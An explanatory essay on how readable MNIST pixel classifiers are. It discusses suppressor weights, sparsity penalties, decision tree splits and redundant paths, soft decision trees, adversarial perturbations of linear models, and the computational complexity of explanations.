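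If the same weights, 1 and −1, are applied to two pixels that vary independently and by the same amount, the pattern becomes (0.5, −0.5), so ink at pixel 2 does go with a lower score. This classifier is identical to the earlier one in every parameter and operation, yet in the earlier case pixel 2 carried no information about the score. A reader can distinguish the two cases only by examining the images.

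This seriously limits what a person can learn from a fully visible model, because pixel-level transparency covers the inputs, parameters and operations, while the pixel covariance matrix Σ comes from the data. For MNIST, Σ has 307,720 distinct entries, compared with 784 weights for a class. In practice nobody needs to write the matrix out, because a program can run the classifier on a few thousand images and measure how each pixel varies with the score. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that even a simple model can't be interpreted unambiguously unless the reader knows how its training data came about.

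Patterns have weaknesses too. The formula assumes that the pixels depend linearly on the score, apart from uncorrelated noise. The resulting pattern also describes whatever the classifier extracts, which may not be the true signal. If the classifier for the stained paper had weights 1 and −0.5, it would cancel only half the stain. With S and D equal, its pattern would be (1.2, 0.4), and pixel 2 would look informative again. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Anything else correlated with the class will also appear in the pattern. If most of the 3s had come from a scanner that darkened the left margin, the margin would appear in the pattern for 3, and the formula could not separate it from the pen strokes.

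The same paper also shows that, for a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares (minimising the squared difference between the score and the label), the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each pixel with the label. When the label is 1 for a 3 and 0 for any other digit, that covariance is proportional to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of all the other digits. Anyone with the dataset could therefore draw the pattern without training a classifier. Haufe and colleagues accept that, although such a classifier improves the predictions, interpreting it adds nothing to what one could learn by studying each input separately. The equivalence is not exact when training uses a penalty or a different measure of error, as logistic regression does.

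They tested the method on simulated data that resembled small images, with 64 inputs in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared as two blobs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class also had two blobs, one in the upper left and one in the upper right. The signal made up 10 percent of the data, the distractor 60 percent and random noise the rest. Over 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, the weights of a logistic regression without a penalty had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal map, while the patterns computed from the classifiers' weights had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The weights were also large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and they were so consistent across datasets that a significance test would have found them significant.

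Haufe and colleagues generated the simulated data from the same kind of linear model that the formula assumes, with a distractor six times as strong as the signal, so the simulation favoured the formula. It is good evidence that weights can mislead even when there is plenty of data, but it does not show how misleading the template for a handwritten 3 is.

### Two kinds of change to an image

The weights do describe the model correctly, so they are the right thing to consult when predicting what the classifier will do with an altered image file. If someone edits the file so that pixel 2 rises by 50 and pixel 1 stays the same, the score for the stained paper falls by exactly 50. The pattern has a 0 for pixel 2, so a reader who used it to predict the score would wrongly expect no change.

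But if the paper itself gets darker before anyone scans it, both pixels rise by 50 and the score does not change. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues use an example of this kind to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature, given that its output is statistically independent of the suppressor. Their argument is compatible with the defender's, because theirs concerns a change to the scene, which can alter several pixels at once, while the defender's concerns a change to a single stored number. A weight gives the effect of changing that number on the score, but does not directly show how a change to the scene would affect it.

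The difference matters when a person inspects a model for faults. A large weight on a background pixel may mean that the classifier has learned to recognise the background, as the hypothetical basketball classifier had learned to recognise orange, or that it subtracts the background so that its predictions don't depend on it. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from the other inputs, and an auditor cannot tell which from the weight alone.

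The same problem arises with inputs other than pixels. In another of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then needs a weight on age to correct for that rise. A reader could mistake age for a risk factor, even though both inputs are meaningful to a doctor. Lipton's test of decomposability requires inputs that have intuitive explanations of their own. Age and blood pressure meet that requirement, but his proposal to describe weights as strengths of association still fails here.

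Post-hoc explanations do not solve this problem. Several popular methods for finding important pixels return the weights when applied to a linear model, including those on suppressors. Other methods remove or scramble a pixel and measure how much worse the predictions get. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses two methods of this type and finds that both give importance to a suppressor, whereas the pattern gives it none. Removing the suppressor, pixel 2, makes the predictions less accurate because the classifier needs it to cancel the stain, even though pixel 2 contains no information about the class on its own.

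Researchers have since extended the argument beyond linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same two-input example and notes that suppressors also affect common methods for explaining machine learning models in general. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which extend the pattern to non-linear models and have done better than earlier methods on test data with known answers.

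*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* claims that suppressors refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This is too broad if "interpret" includes running the model or working out the effect of an edit, since suppressors make neither harder. The claim does hold if "interpret" means taking each coloured square as evidence for or against a digit, which is a natural way to read a template. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues are more moderate and accept that simple models can make some interpretations easier. They give the example of sparse models, which leave fewer inputs to investigate.

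### What happens when most weights are zero

A sparse template has fewer weights to explain. The usual way to get one is to train with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. This makes the classifier quicker to simulate by hand, but it can make the template misleading. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly interchangeable, so the penalty may keep the weight on one pixel and remove the weight on another that is about as informative.

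If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the score depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 0.6, the weights could be 0.6 and 0, 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.3. The L1 penalty is 0.6 in all three cases, so it doesn't determine which pair is chosen. The L2 penalty is 0.36 for the first two and 0.18 for the third, so using it leads to equal weights.

Neighbouring pixels in real images differ slightly, and under an L1 penalty, differences that no viewer could see determine how the weight is divided between them. If the second pixel is always 1 percent higher than the first, the classifier can get the same score from the second pixel alone with a weight of 0.594. This choice has the lowest L1 penalty, so the first pixel's weight drops to zero. Under an L2 penalty, the weights would barely change, to about 0.297 and 0.300. Across a whole stroke, the L1 penalty can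 turn a continuous curve of weights into scattered dots.

The scikit-learn demonstration shows the nonzero weights of its L1-penalized classifier as ten 28-by-28 images, one for each digit. In the version of the page where 74.57 percent of the weights are zero, each digit has about 199 nonzero weights out of 784 on average. The page reports no test with readers to support its claim that sparse weights are easier to interpret. According to the page, the classifier is also significantly less accurate than a linear model with an L2 penalty.

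The blank squares in these images can also mislead a reader. A pixel's weight may be zero because the classifier uses a neighbouring pixel instead. A pixel with zero weight for the class 3 can still affect whether the output is a 3, because the classifier compares ten scores. If a pixel's weight is 0 for the class 3 and −0.5 for the class 8, ink there favours 3 over 8.

Haufe and colleagues point out that sparse weights don't imply a sparse pattern either. If two identical pixels have weights of 1 and 0, the pattern is (1, 1), because both pixels vary with the score. In the stained paper example, two pixels had non-zero weights but only one was informative. A sparse template can therefore mislead someone who wants to know where the class shows up in the image, either by leaving out informative pixels or by including uninformative ones.

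In their simulation, the L1 penalty still helped somewhat. It raised the correlation between the weights and the true signal map from 0.44 without a penalty to 0.65. The L2 penalty, which sets almost no weights to exactly zero, raised it to 0.76. The false blob in the upper right corner appeared in all three sets of weights.

There is a mathematical reason why an L2 penalty makes templates look more like the thing they are supposed to detect. For a least-squares classifier, the weights are

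w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ c

where λ is the strength of the penalty, c is the covariance of each pixel with the label, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When λ is small, the covariances between pixels in Σ shape the weights, and that is how the classifier cancels noise. As λ grows, Σ matters less and less, and the weights approach c divided by λ. The template for 3 then approaches the average 3 minus the average of the other digits, the same picture that the pattern formula gives for a classifier without a penalty.

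Designers can make the penalty too strong. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia show results for a linear classifier with an L2 penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The slides label one row of results as overfitting and another as possible "oversmoothing". A template may look very much like a digit because a strong penalty has kept the classifier from correcting for noise. A more accurate classifier trained on the same images might have a template that is harder to recognise.

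## What do the splits of a decision tree over pixels tell a reader?

To understand a decision tree, a person has to read its splits, because the tree has no weights to arrange as a picture. Each split is a question that divides the images reaching it into two groups.

A small invented tree has three splits. The first tests whether pixel 406, just off the centre of the grid, exceeds 100. If it does, the second tests whether pixel 347, two rows higher and three columns to the left, exceeds 50. If pixel 347 does not exceed 50, the third tests whether pixel 518, four rows below pixel 406, exceeds 80.

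Suppose a handwritten 3 has the values 210, 0 and 12 at these pixels. The first answer is yes because the middle bar of the 3 crosses the centre. The second is no because a 3 is open on the left, and the third is no because pixel 518 falls in the gap between the middle bar and the bottom curve. The image reaches a leaf labelled 3, and its path can be written as a sentence: if pixel 406 is above 100, pixel 347 is at most 50 and pixel 518 is at most 80, the image is a 3.

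This sentence covers everything the tree did with the image, but it is a poor description of a 3. A blank image with one dark dot at pixel 406 also meets all three conditions. The remarks about the bar, the open side and the gap came from someone who knows what a 3 looks like, and the tree contains no such knowledge.

Lipton's blood-pressure node selects a group of patients that doctors already have a name for and can describe in some detail without seeing the tree, whereas the group of images with ink at pixel 406 has no name and includes examples of almost every digit.

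*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* converts every pixel to ink or blank paper before training by comparing its value with 70, which removes arbitrary thresholds such as 100 from the splits. Each split then tests only whether a pixel has ink. This is easier to put into words, but the reader still doesn't know why the tree tests that pixel. The paper calls decision trees "not a natural choice" for recognising digits, and uses MNIST partly because the dataset has so many inputs.

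A small demonstration from 2020 compared a decision tree that used raw pixel values with one that used five measurements people can name: each digit's average brightness, amount of outline, number of corners, width and height. With three questions on each path, the pixel tree classified about 50 percent of the images correctly and the measurement tree 33 percent. The measurement tree needed ten questions on a path to reach about 50 percent.

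The person who ran the demonstration could explain splits in the second tree. The tree labelled any digit less than 7.5 pixels wide a 1, which makes sense because 1 is usually the thinnest digit. Lower down, it used the number of corners to tell 7s from 4s, which have more corners. The same person could not say why training had chosen those pixels for the pixel tree.

This is only an illustration. It records one person's attempt to read two trees, and the five measurements were crude. Height can't have helped much, for example, because MNIST's preparation scales every digit to fit the same box, so most digits are about equally tall. A tree with three questions on each path has only eight leaves, so it can output at most eight of the ten digits. The tree with the readable splits is also not transparent at the pixel level, because the reader has to trust the programs that found the outlines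 and counted the corners.

### Why training picks a particular pixel

*An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* describes how CART chooses each question. It goes through every input at every node and takes the split that most reduces a measure of mixture called the Gini index:

Gini index = 1 − (p₀² + p₁² + … + p₉²)

where p₀ to p₉ are the shares of the ten digits among the images at that node. The index is 0 if all the images show the same digit and 0.5 if they are an even mix of two.

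Suppose 50 3s and 50 8s reach a node. A question about one pixel sends 40 of the 8s and 10 of the 3s to the "yes" side, and the rest to the "no" side. Each side then has an index of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, so the question reduces the index by 0.18. Suppose the pixel next to it sorts the images in the same way, except that one more 8 goes to the "no" side. Its reduction is about 0.168, so the tree uses the first pixel, and that choice depends on how one person wrote a single 8.

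With 784 pixels and 255 useful thresholds for each, CART has almost 200,000 questions to choose from at the first node, and many are nearly as good as the one it picks. The same comparison gives some evidence that other questions would work about as well. A method called TAO started from finished CART trees and chose the questions again, node by node, to reduce errors. On MNIST, the new trees had the same average size, and their test accuracy rose only from 88.05 to 88.52 percent.

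A reader who has the training images can recompute the Gini index for every candidate split and confirm that a split on pixel 406 scored best. This fully explains why the tree tests that pixel, but it is a fact about the 60,000 training images and doesn't explain what a 3 is.

Splits further down the tree are harder to read because their meaning depends on earlier splits. In the stained-paper example from the discussion of linear weights, a stroke adds 100 to pixel 1, while a stain adds the same random amount, here from 0 to 149, to pixels 1 and 2. If pixel 1 is above 99, the sheet has a stroke or a heavy stain. If pixel 2 is then 99 or less, the stain is too light to account for pixel 1, so there must be a stroke. Pixel 2 on its own has no connection with the stroke, but a reader who sees the path "pixel 1 above 99, pixel 2 at most 99, therefore stroke" could easily conclude that a pale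 pixel 2 is a sign of one. CART would not split on pixel 2 first, because doing so would not reduce the Gini index, but that split becomes useful after the split on pixel 1.

### The same shape in many places

If a digit moves one column to the side, every question in the tree tests a different part of the drawing. Take a 1 whose stroke is two pixels wide and fills columns 13 and 14. Pixel 406 is in column 14, so the answer to the first question is yes. If the stroke moves one column to the left, pixel 406 is blank and the image goes to the other half of the tree, along with most of the zeros. One different answer near the top of a tree replaces the rest of the path, whereas in a linear classifier the shift changes many products, but some of the changes may cancel out in the sum.

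MNIST's centring doesn't prevent shifts of this size, because it uses the centre of mass, so a change to one part of a digit moves all the others. Suppose someone adds a tail to a 9, and the tail contains a tenth of the total ink and is centred ten pixels below the centre of the rest. The centre of mass drops by one pixel, so centring moves the whole digit up by one row, including the unchanged loop.

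A tree can handle this only by testing for the same shape in different places. If pixel 406 is blank, there may still be a vertical stroke one column to the left, so the tree needs another split to check for it, and perhaps others for strokes that are further away or slanted. The splits for one shape end up scattered over many branches, and nothing in the tree shows that they belong together.

The size of trained trees gives an idea of how much scattering there is. *An Experimental Comparison* reports these averages over ten runs on MNIST pixels, for methods that test one pixel at a time:

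| Method | Questions on the longest path | Leaves | Leaves per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART, in R | 18.3 | 805 | 81 |
| CART, in Python | 19.0 | 900 | 90 |
| C5.0 | 19.0 | 942 | 94 |
| GUIDE | 8.5 | 59 | 6 |

The last column divides the leaves equally among the ten digits, which real trees won't do exactly. To describe everything one of the CART trees treats as a 3, a reader would have to combine roughly 80 or 90 sentences like the one above, some with 18 or 19 conditions. GUIDE, which chooses its questions using statistical tests, grew much smaller trees, but they correctly classified only about 76 percent of their training images, compared with 93 to 95 percent for the others.

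A tree with 900 leaves has 899 questions, each with a pixel number and a threshold. Together with the leaf labels, that makes about 2,700 numbers, around a third of the linear classifier's 7,850. But the linear classifier's numbers form ten pictures, one for each digit. A reader could also draw each of the tree's paths on the 28 by 28 grid, marking the pixels that must be dark and those that must be pale, but this would take 900 drawings, each with at most a couple of dozen marks.

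### When a path gives more than its reasons

People often treat the path as the explanation of a tree's output. For example, they explain why an image was labelled 3 by listing the conditions it met. Those conditions always guarantee the output, but some of them can be irrelevant to it.

The simplest case is a tree for "a or b", which should output yes if either condition is true. The tree has to test one of them first, say a. If a is true, the output is yes. If a is false, the tree tests b. An input with a false and b true therefore follows the path "a is false, b is true, so yes". But because b is true, the output would have been yes whatever a was.

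For example, a could be ink in column 14, b could be ink in column 13, and the output could be "there is a vertical stroke". The path for a stroke in column 13 then includes the condition that column 14 is blank, and a reader may think the blank column helped to identify the stroke.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that this redundancy can grow without limit. The example extends to m true-or-false features, any one of which is enough for a yes if it is true. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a "true" ends the path, and a "false" leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. The path on which only the last feature is true therefore contains m − 1 irrelevant answers. With ten pixels, that path has ten conditions, and only the last one matters. This happens whatever order the features are tested in, so even the smallest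 possible tree for this task contains such a path.

One of their examples uses a very small image, a tic-tac-toe board. A program designed to find the best small tree produced one that classifies boards by testing which squares contain an x. One path has five conditions: no x in the centre, the top left or the bottom left, and an x in both right corners. Izza and colleagues go through all eight combinations of x and no x in the first three squares and show that the output never changes as long as both right corners contain an x. The three conditions on those squares, 60 percent of the path, are therefore irrelevant.

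A program can find the needless conditions on a path quickly by testing them one at a time. It removes a condition and searches the tree for a leaf with a different label that an input could now reach. If it finds one, it puts the condition back, and otherwise it leaves the condition out. What remains is a sufficient reason, a set of inputs, with none that can be left out, whose values fix the output whatever the other inputs are. It may not be the smallest such set, which can be much harder to find. Removing the needless conditions from all the paths of a tree took a fraction of a second on average.

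Izza and colleagues ran this check on trees for a wide range of public datasets. With one training program, 32.1 percent of paths contained at least one needless condition, and with another, 46.9 percent did. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, and every tree had at least one such path. Their earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), had already found that in most cases trees have such paths.

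Deep trees gave the most extreme results. In a tree for thyroid disease, one path had 40 tests, although five or six inputs were enough to determine the output. Part of this gap probably exists because the program that grew the tree often tested the same input several times on one path.

These figures may not apply to digits. The datasets in the main experiments had between 2 and 58 inputs, and most had only a few classes. One exception was a set of handwritten digits, each recorded as 16 numbers. The tree that Izza and colleagues report for it had 61 paths, none with a needless condition. In a tree for capital letters, 1 percent of the paths had one. This makes sense because a condition is needless only if every input that meets the path's other conditions gets the same label, which is less likely with 10 or 26 labels than with two. Trees that only decide whether an image shows a 3, like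 those in *A Uniform Language*, have two labels, so they might have many more needless conditions.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. Needless conditions on a path matter to someone who reads it afterwards as a list of reasons. They don't matter for hand simulation, because a person has to answer every question on the path to find the leaf. Izza and colleagues argue that the good reputation of trees as a source of explanations rests on a program being able to work out short reasons efficiently. A person who uses such a program gets correct reasons from its output rather than from reading the tree.

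### Do large trees keep readable parts?

In a 2020 survey of explainable AI, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that a small tree is simulatable, meaning that a person can work through the whole model. They say that a growing tree loses first this property and then decomposability, which means that each part can be explained. It is then only algorithmically transparent, meaning that a person can understand the process that produces its output. *An Experimental Comparison* likewise says that trees with many nodes become extremely difficult to interpret.

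The opposing view is that a tree whose inputs people understand remains decomposable at any size. Lipton's definition supports this, since it requires an intuitive explanation of each part but sets no limit on the number of parts. A question about blood pressure is no harder to understand in a tree with 900 questions than in a tree with three.

The disagreement depends on what counts as a part. If a part is a single question, its meaning does not depend on the size of the tree. But most questions apply to only some of the cases. If the question about blood pressure comes first, it picks out all patients with a pressure over 150, as Lipton says. If it comes twelfth, it picks out only those whose answers to the previous eleven questions led to it, and a doctor who wants to know why it comes at that point has to consider all eleven. If a part is a question together with those leading to it,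 parts become harder to explain as paths get longer, though the number of questions elsewhere in the tree still makes no difference.

A large pixel tree lacks readable parts on both views, but the remedy differs between them. The 2020 demonstration suggests that cutting the tree back wouldn't be enough, since the person who grew a pixel tree with only seven questions still didn't understand its splits. Such a tree is simulatable but not decomposable, which doesn't fit an account in which trees lose simulatability first as they grow.

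Even algorithmic transparency is weaker for trees than for linear models, because the usual training doesn't guarantee the best tree. According to *An Experimental Comparison*, one method that does guarantee the best tree can usually handle only trees with at most four questions on a path.

### Putting pictures at the nodes

If single pixels are what makes the questions unreadable, a tree could ask about larger patterns. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, give every node a filter, which is a set of 784 weights like the template of a linear classifier. The weighted sum of the pixels, plus a bias, determines the probability of going right:

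p = σ(x·w + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. An extra factor in the formula moves the sums further from 0, so most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Each leaf holds a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits. To classify an image, the tree multiplies the probabilities along each path and uses the leaf with the highest product. The explanation is the list of filters on the path to that leaf, with the direction taken at each.

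Frosst and Hinton show a tree trained on MNIST with four filters on each path. At one of the lowest nodes, only 3 and 8 are still likely, and the filter responds to ink in the two areas that would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8. A reader can describe this as a test of whether the left side is closed. Someone who knows digits would use much the same test, which was not true of any split in the pixel tree. The first filter was also readable in a tree for Connect 4, a game in which players drop pieces into an upright grid. It separated games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

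Much of the gain comes from comparing only two digits. A linear classifier's template for 3 has to distinguish it from nine other digits at once, while this filter only has to distinguish a 3 from an 8. But because it only compares those two, the filter will also sort a badly written 5 as a 3 or an 8 if one reaches the node, so the reader has to know which digits the earlier filters have removed. Since a filter is a set of linear weights, it can also contain suppressor pixels, so a dark patch in the picture might be there to cancel out the thickness of the pen.

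These trees also take much more work to run than ordinary ones. Frosst and Hinton's larger trees had eight filters on each path, so following one path takes 6,272 multiplications, not far below the linear classifier's 7,840. Taking the likelier branch at each node doesn't always lead to the path with the highest product of branch probabilities. If the product is above 0.5, no other path can have a higher one, and the reader can stop. Otherwise, they have to check more filters, in the worst case all 255 in the tree.

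Frosst and Hinton found that averaging the predictions of all the leaves was slightly more accurate than using one leaf's, but they decided against it because every filter in the tree would then be part of every explanation. However, they did use a neural network to help train the tree. A tree trained on the correct labels alone reached at most 94.45 percent accuracy on test images, while one that also learned from the network's predictions reached 96.76 percent. The finished tree doesn't use the network, so it is still transparent at the pixel level. But explaining why a filter looks as it does may now require explaining the network's predictions.

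Oblique trees also have a filter at each node, but they make hard yes-or-no decisions. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* describes the weights in the smaller of its two examples on MNIST pixels as very informative, because they show the strokes that separate a 4 from a 9. Neither this paper nor Frosst and Hinton's tested whether other readers see the same things in the filters. Both papers discuss filters that are easy to describe, but a tree with 255 filters may contain many that are hard to describe.

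*End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees* (2017) makes the questions still more powerful by putting a small neural network at each node. It stops at ten leaves, aiming for one per digit. The tree classified 98.2 percent of the test images correctly, and its nine questions would fit on a page. A reader could see which digits each question separates, and might find the order informative. But each question is a network with about 5,400 parameters, and a reader can't tell from the tree how that network distinguishes the digits.

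## What can be proved about a pixel classifier that nobody can read?

A program can easily process 7,850 numbers or 900 leaves, so it can prove facts about a visible classifier that a reader would never find by looking. Some of these facts are about training, and others hold for every possible image. The proofs rely on the weights or the splits, so pixel-level transparency is useful even when the model is far too big to read.

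### One solution for linear models, many for trees

Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency is the linear model, whose training provably reaches a unique solution. Logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s shows where the proof comes from. Training looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

total loss = Σ −log(probability given to the correct digit) + (λ/2) Σ w²

The first sum runs over the training images. The second is the L2 penalty, which runs over the weights, and λ sets its strength.

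The total is convex, which means that a plot of it against the weights is shaped like a bowl. A straight line between any two points on the surface never passes below it, so training can't get stuck in a hollow that isn't the lowest point. The L2 penalty makes the bowl curve upwards in every direction, which leaves exactly one best set of weights. Without it there may be many, or none. A corner pixel that is blank in every training image has no effect on the first sum, so any weight there would do equally well. And if some set of weights separates the 3s from the 7s perfectly, doubling those weights always lowers the loss further, so they would grow forever. (An L1 penalty keeps the bowl shape, but its bottom can be flat, as with the two identical pixels that could share a weight in any proportion.)

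At the lowest point the slope is zero in every direction, and this gives a formula for the weight of each pixel j:

wⱼ = (1/λ) Σ (y − p) xⱼ

Here y is 1 for a 3 and 0 for a 7, p is the finished classifier's probability that the image is a 3, and xⱼ is the ink at pixel j in each training image. A training 3 with p = 0.9 adds a tenth of its ink to the sum, and a training 7 with p = 0.4 subtracts four tenths of its ink. The template is therefore a weighted sum of the training images, in which an image counts more the further p is from y.

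Two people who use the same images and the same λ will get the same weights, whatever values they start from. A strange weight must therefore come from the images or the penalty, not from an accident of one training run. But a reader can't tell from the formula whether the weight marks ink that is typical of a 3 or cancels out the thickness of the pen, because the formula gives each weight as a sum over roughly 12,000 images. Lipton claims only that algorithmic transparency may give some confidence in a system that has to retrain itself automatically on new data.

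CART, the usual method for growing a tree, is just as easy to describe but has no such guarantee. Suppose an image belongs to a class when exactly one of two pixels has ink, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree can classify every image with three questions, one about the first pixel and then one about the second pixel on each branch. But a question about either pixel alone leaves an even mix of classes on both sides, so it doesn't reduce the Gini index. If a third pixel has ink slightly more often in one class, CART will start with that pixel. As long as all four combinations still occur on both sides, each side then needs three more questions, so the tree has at least seven instead of three.

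Searching for the best decision tree is rarely practical. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) cites the result that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Greedy growing is also unstable. In the earlier example with 50 3s and 50 8s, a single 8 decided which of two neighbouring pixels the tree tested. If that 8 had been drawn differently, the tree might have tested the other pixel, which would have sent different images down each branch and could have changed all the later tests. Replacing one image only slightly changes a linear model with a strong L2 penalty. Someone who finds pixel 406 at the top of a tree can't tell whether almost any sample of digits would have put it there or whether one image decided it. They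 would have to grow the tree again on slightly different samples to find out.

### How far an image must change before the output does

The weights of a linear classifier also give an exact answer to a question about individual images: how much do the pixels have to change before the output changes? Let f(x) = w·x + b be the score of the 3-versus-7 classifier, which outputs 3 when the score is positive and 7 when it is negative. Suppose each pixel can change by at most ε. A pixel with a positive weight lowers the score most by losing ε of its ink, and a pixel with a negative weight does so by gaining ε. Either way the score falls by ε times the size of the weight. These falls simply add up, so the largest possible fall is ε Σ|w|. The output can flip once this equals the score, which happens at

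ε = |f(x)| / Σ|w|

Suppose a classifier has 784 weights with an average absolute value of 0.05, and it gives an image a score of 4, which logistic regression converts to a 98 percent probability that the image is a 3. The absolute values of the weights add up to 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so ε, the change per pixel needed to bring the score to 0, is 4 / 39.2. This is about 0.10 on a scale where 0 is white and 1 is black, or 26 of the 255 steps in an image file. Each pixel's change moves the score by only about 0.005, but all 784 changes move it in the same direction.

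Random changes of the same size would do very little. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and each pixel goes up or down by 0.10 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.14, which is 28 times less. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for an altered image with twice the minimum change, which exactly reverses the score. The score of 4 would become −4, so the classifier would be 98 percent sure of a 7.

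The formula allows pixel values beyond pure white and pure black, which a real image file can't contain. If this limit keeps pixels with half of the total weight from changing in the needed direction, the required change is about 0.20.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why tiny, deliberate changes to an image can fool classifiers. The paper pointed out that linear models have this weakness too, although many researchers had blamed the non-linear behaviour of deep networks. A logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST got 1.6 percent of the images wrong. It got 99 percent wrong after the researchers changed each pixel by 0.25 in a direction determined by the sign of its weight.

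A change of 0.25 is visible, but it doesn't stop people from reading the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier ought to cope with a change of this size because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. Someone who predicted this classifier's output by naming the digit they saw would be right on 98.4 percent of the original images and about 1 percent of the altered ones. A picture of the change wouldn't help them much. Goodfellow and colleagues show one, an image of the signs of the weights, and remark that a human observer wouldn't readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

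They also argue that images with more pixels are easier to attack, because the possible shift in the score is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. This holds if the weights stay the same size. But splitting every pixel into four identical ones, each with a quarter of the original weight, changes neither the scores nor the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|w|, so the ε needed to fool the classifier stays the same. More pixels make the classifier easier to fool only if their weights add more to Σ|w| than to the scores of ordinary digits. Weights that cancel noise do this, because they add to Σ|w| while removing something from the score.

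The argument is a proof for linear models but only a hypothesis for deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this hypothesis the generally accepted explanation of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the attack direction than along random directions, which contradicts the hypothesis.

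The formula also gives a guarantee. If ε is 0.10 for an image, altering each pixel by less than 0.10 cannot change the predicted class. That guarantee covers more images than anyone could test. With ten classes, a program applies the formula to the difference between the winning template and each of the other nine, and takes the smallest result. Certifying a linear classifier and attacking it use the same calculation, so full visibility makes both easy.

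Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model can't stay constant around each training image while giving different outputs to different images. A tree can, because its output doesn't change until some pixel crosses a threshold. For the handwritten 3 in the invented tree with three splits, the second pixel needs the smallest change to cross its threshold, a rise from 0 to 51, or 0.20. For a full tree, a program calculates the smallest change needed to reach each leaf with a different label, then takes the smallest of these. However, the guarantee disappears if an image lies close to a threshold. If the first pixel had been 101, just above its threshold of 100, lowering it by one step would have sent the image down the other branch.

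### Pixels that settle the answer

Another kind of proof identifies a set of pixels whose values guarantee the classifier's output, whatever the other pixels are. Such a set is called a sufficient reason, and one exists for any classifier, not only for trees. If needless pixels are allowed, the whole image is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for small ones.

For a two-class linear model, a simple greedy method finds the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with five inputs, each 0 or 1, which could be pixels with or without ink. The model outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of the inputs is at least 5, and in this example the sum is 6.

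| Pixel | Value | Weight | Most the sum can fall if this pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The sum can fall by 1 without changing the output. If all five pixels are free to change, it can fall by 10. The greedy method fixes the pixel with the largest possible fall, then the next largest, until the free pixels can no longer change the output. Fixing pixel 1 leaves a possible fall of 5, fixing pixel 3 as well leaves 2, and fixing pixel 4 leaves 0. Pixels 1, 3 and 4 are therefore a sufficient reason. No smaller set works, because fixing any two pixels leaves a possible fall of at least 2.

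Grey pixels work the same way. A pixel with a positive weight can lower the score by at most its weight times its ink, and a pixel with a negative weight can lower it by at most the size of its weight times the ink it could still gain. The program sorts the pixels once, which takes a fraction of a second for 784 pixels.

The same calculation shows why reasons for linear pixel classifiers tend to be long. Suppose that, for the image with a score of 4, every weight has a size of 0.05 and every pixel is either fully inked or blank. If changing any one of half the pixels would lower the score, changing all 392 of them would lower it by 19.6. Only 79 of them can be left free to change without risking a different output, so the smallest reason consists of the other 313. Uneven weights would give a shorter reason, since a few heavily weighted pixels would account for more of the total.

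Some classifiers decline to answer when the score is close to zero. Fernandes and Rocha (2026) report in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* that reasons for these refusals tend to be longer still. To guarantee a refusal, the fixed pixels have to stop the score from rising or falling too far, so every pixel with a non-zero weight could push the score out of range. Sorting no longer finds the smallest reason, and the problem becomes NP-hard, although Fernandes and Rocha's program still solved it quickly in their tests.

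### Which questions are hard for a computer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer such questions for different kinds of model. It examines whether the common belief that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks has a mathematical counterpart. The models take inputs of 0 or 1 and answer yes or no. In place of trees, the paper uses a slightly more general kind of diagram, in which branches can rejoin and no path tests the same input twice.

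| Question about an image | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few pixels must change to change the output? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Does this set of pixels fix the output? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| How small is the smallest set that does? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some pixels fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

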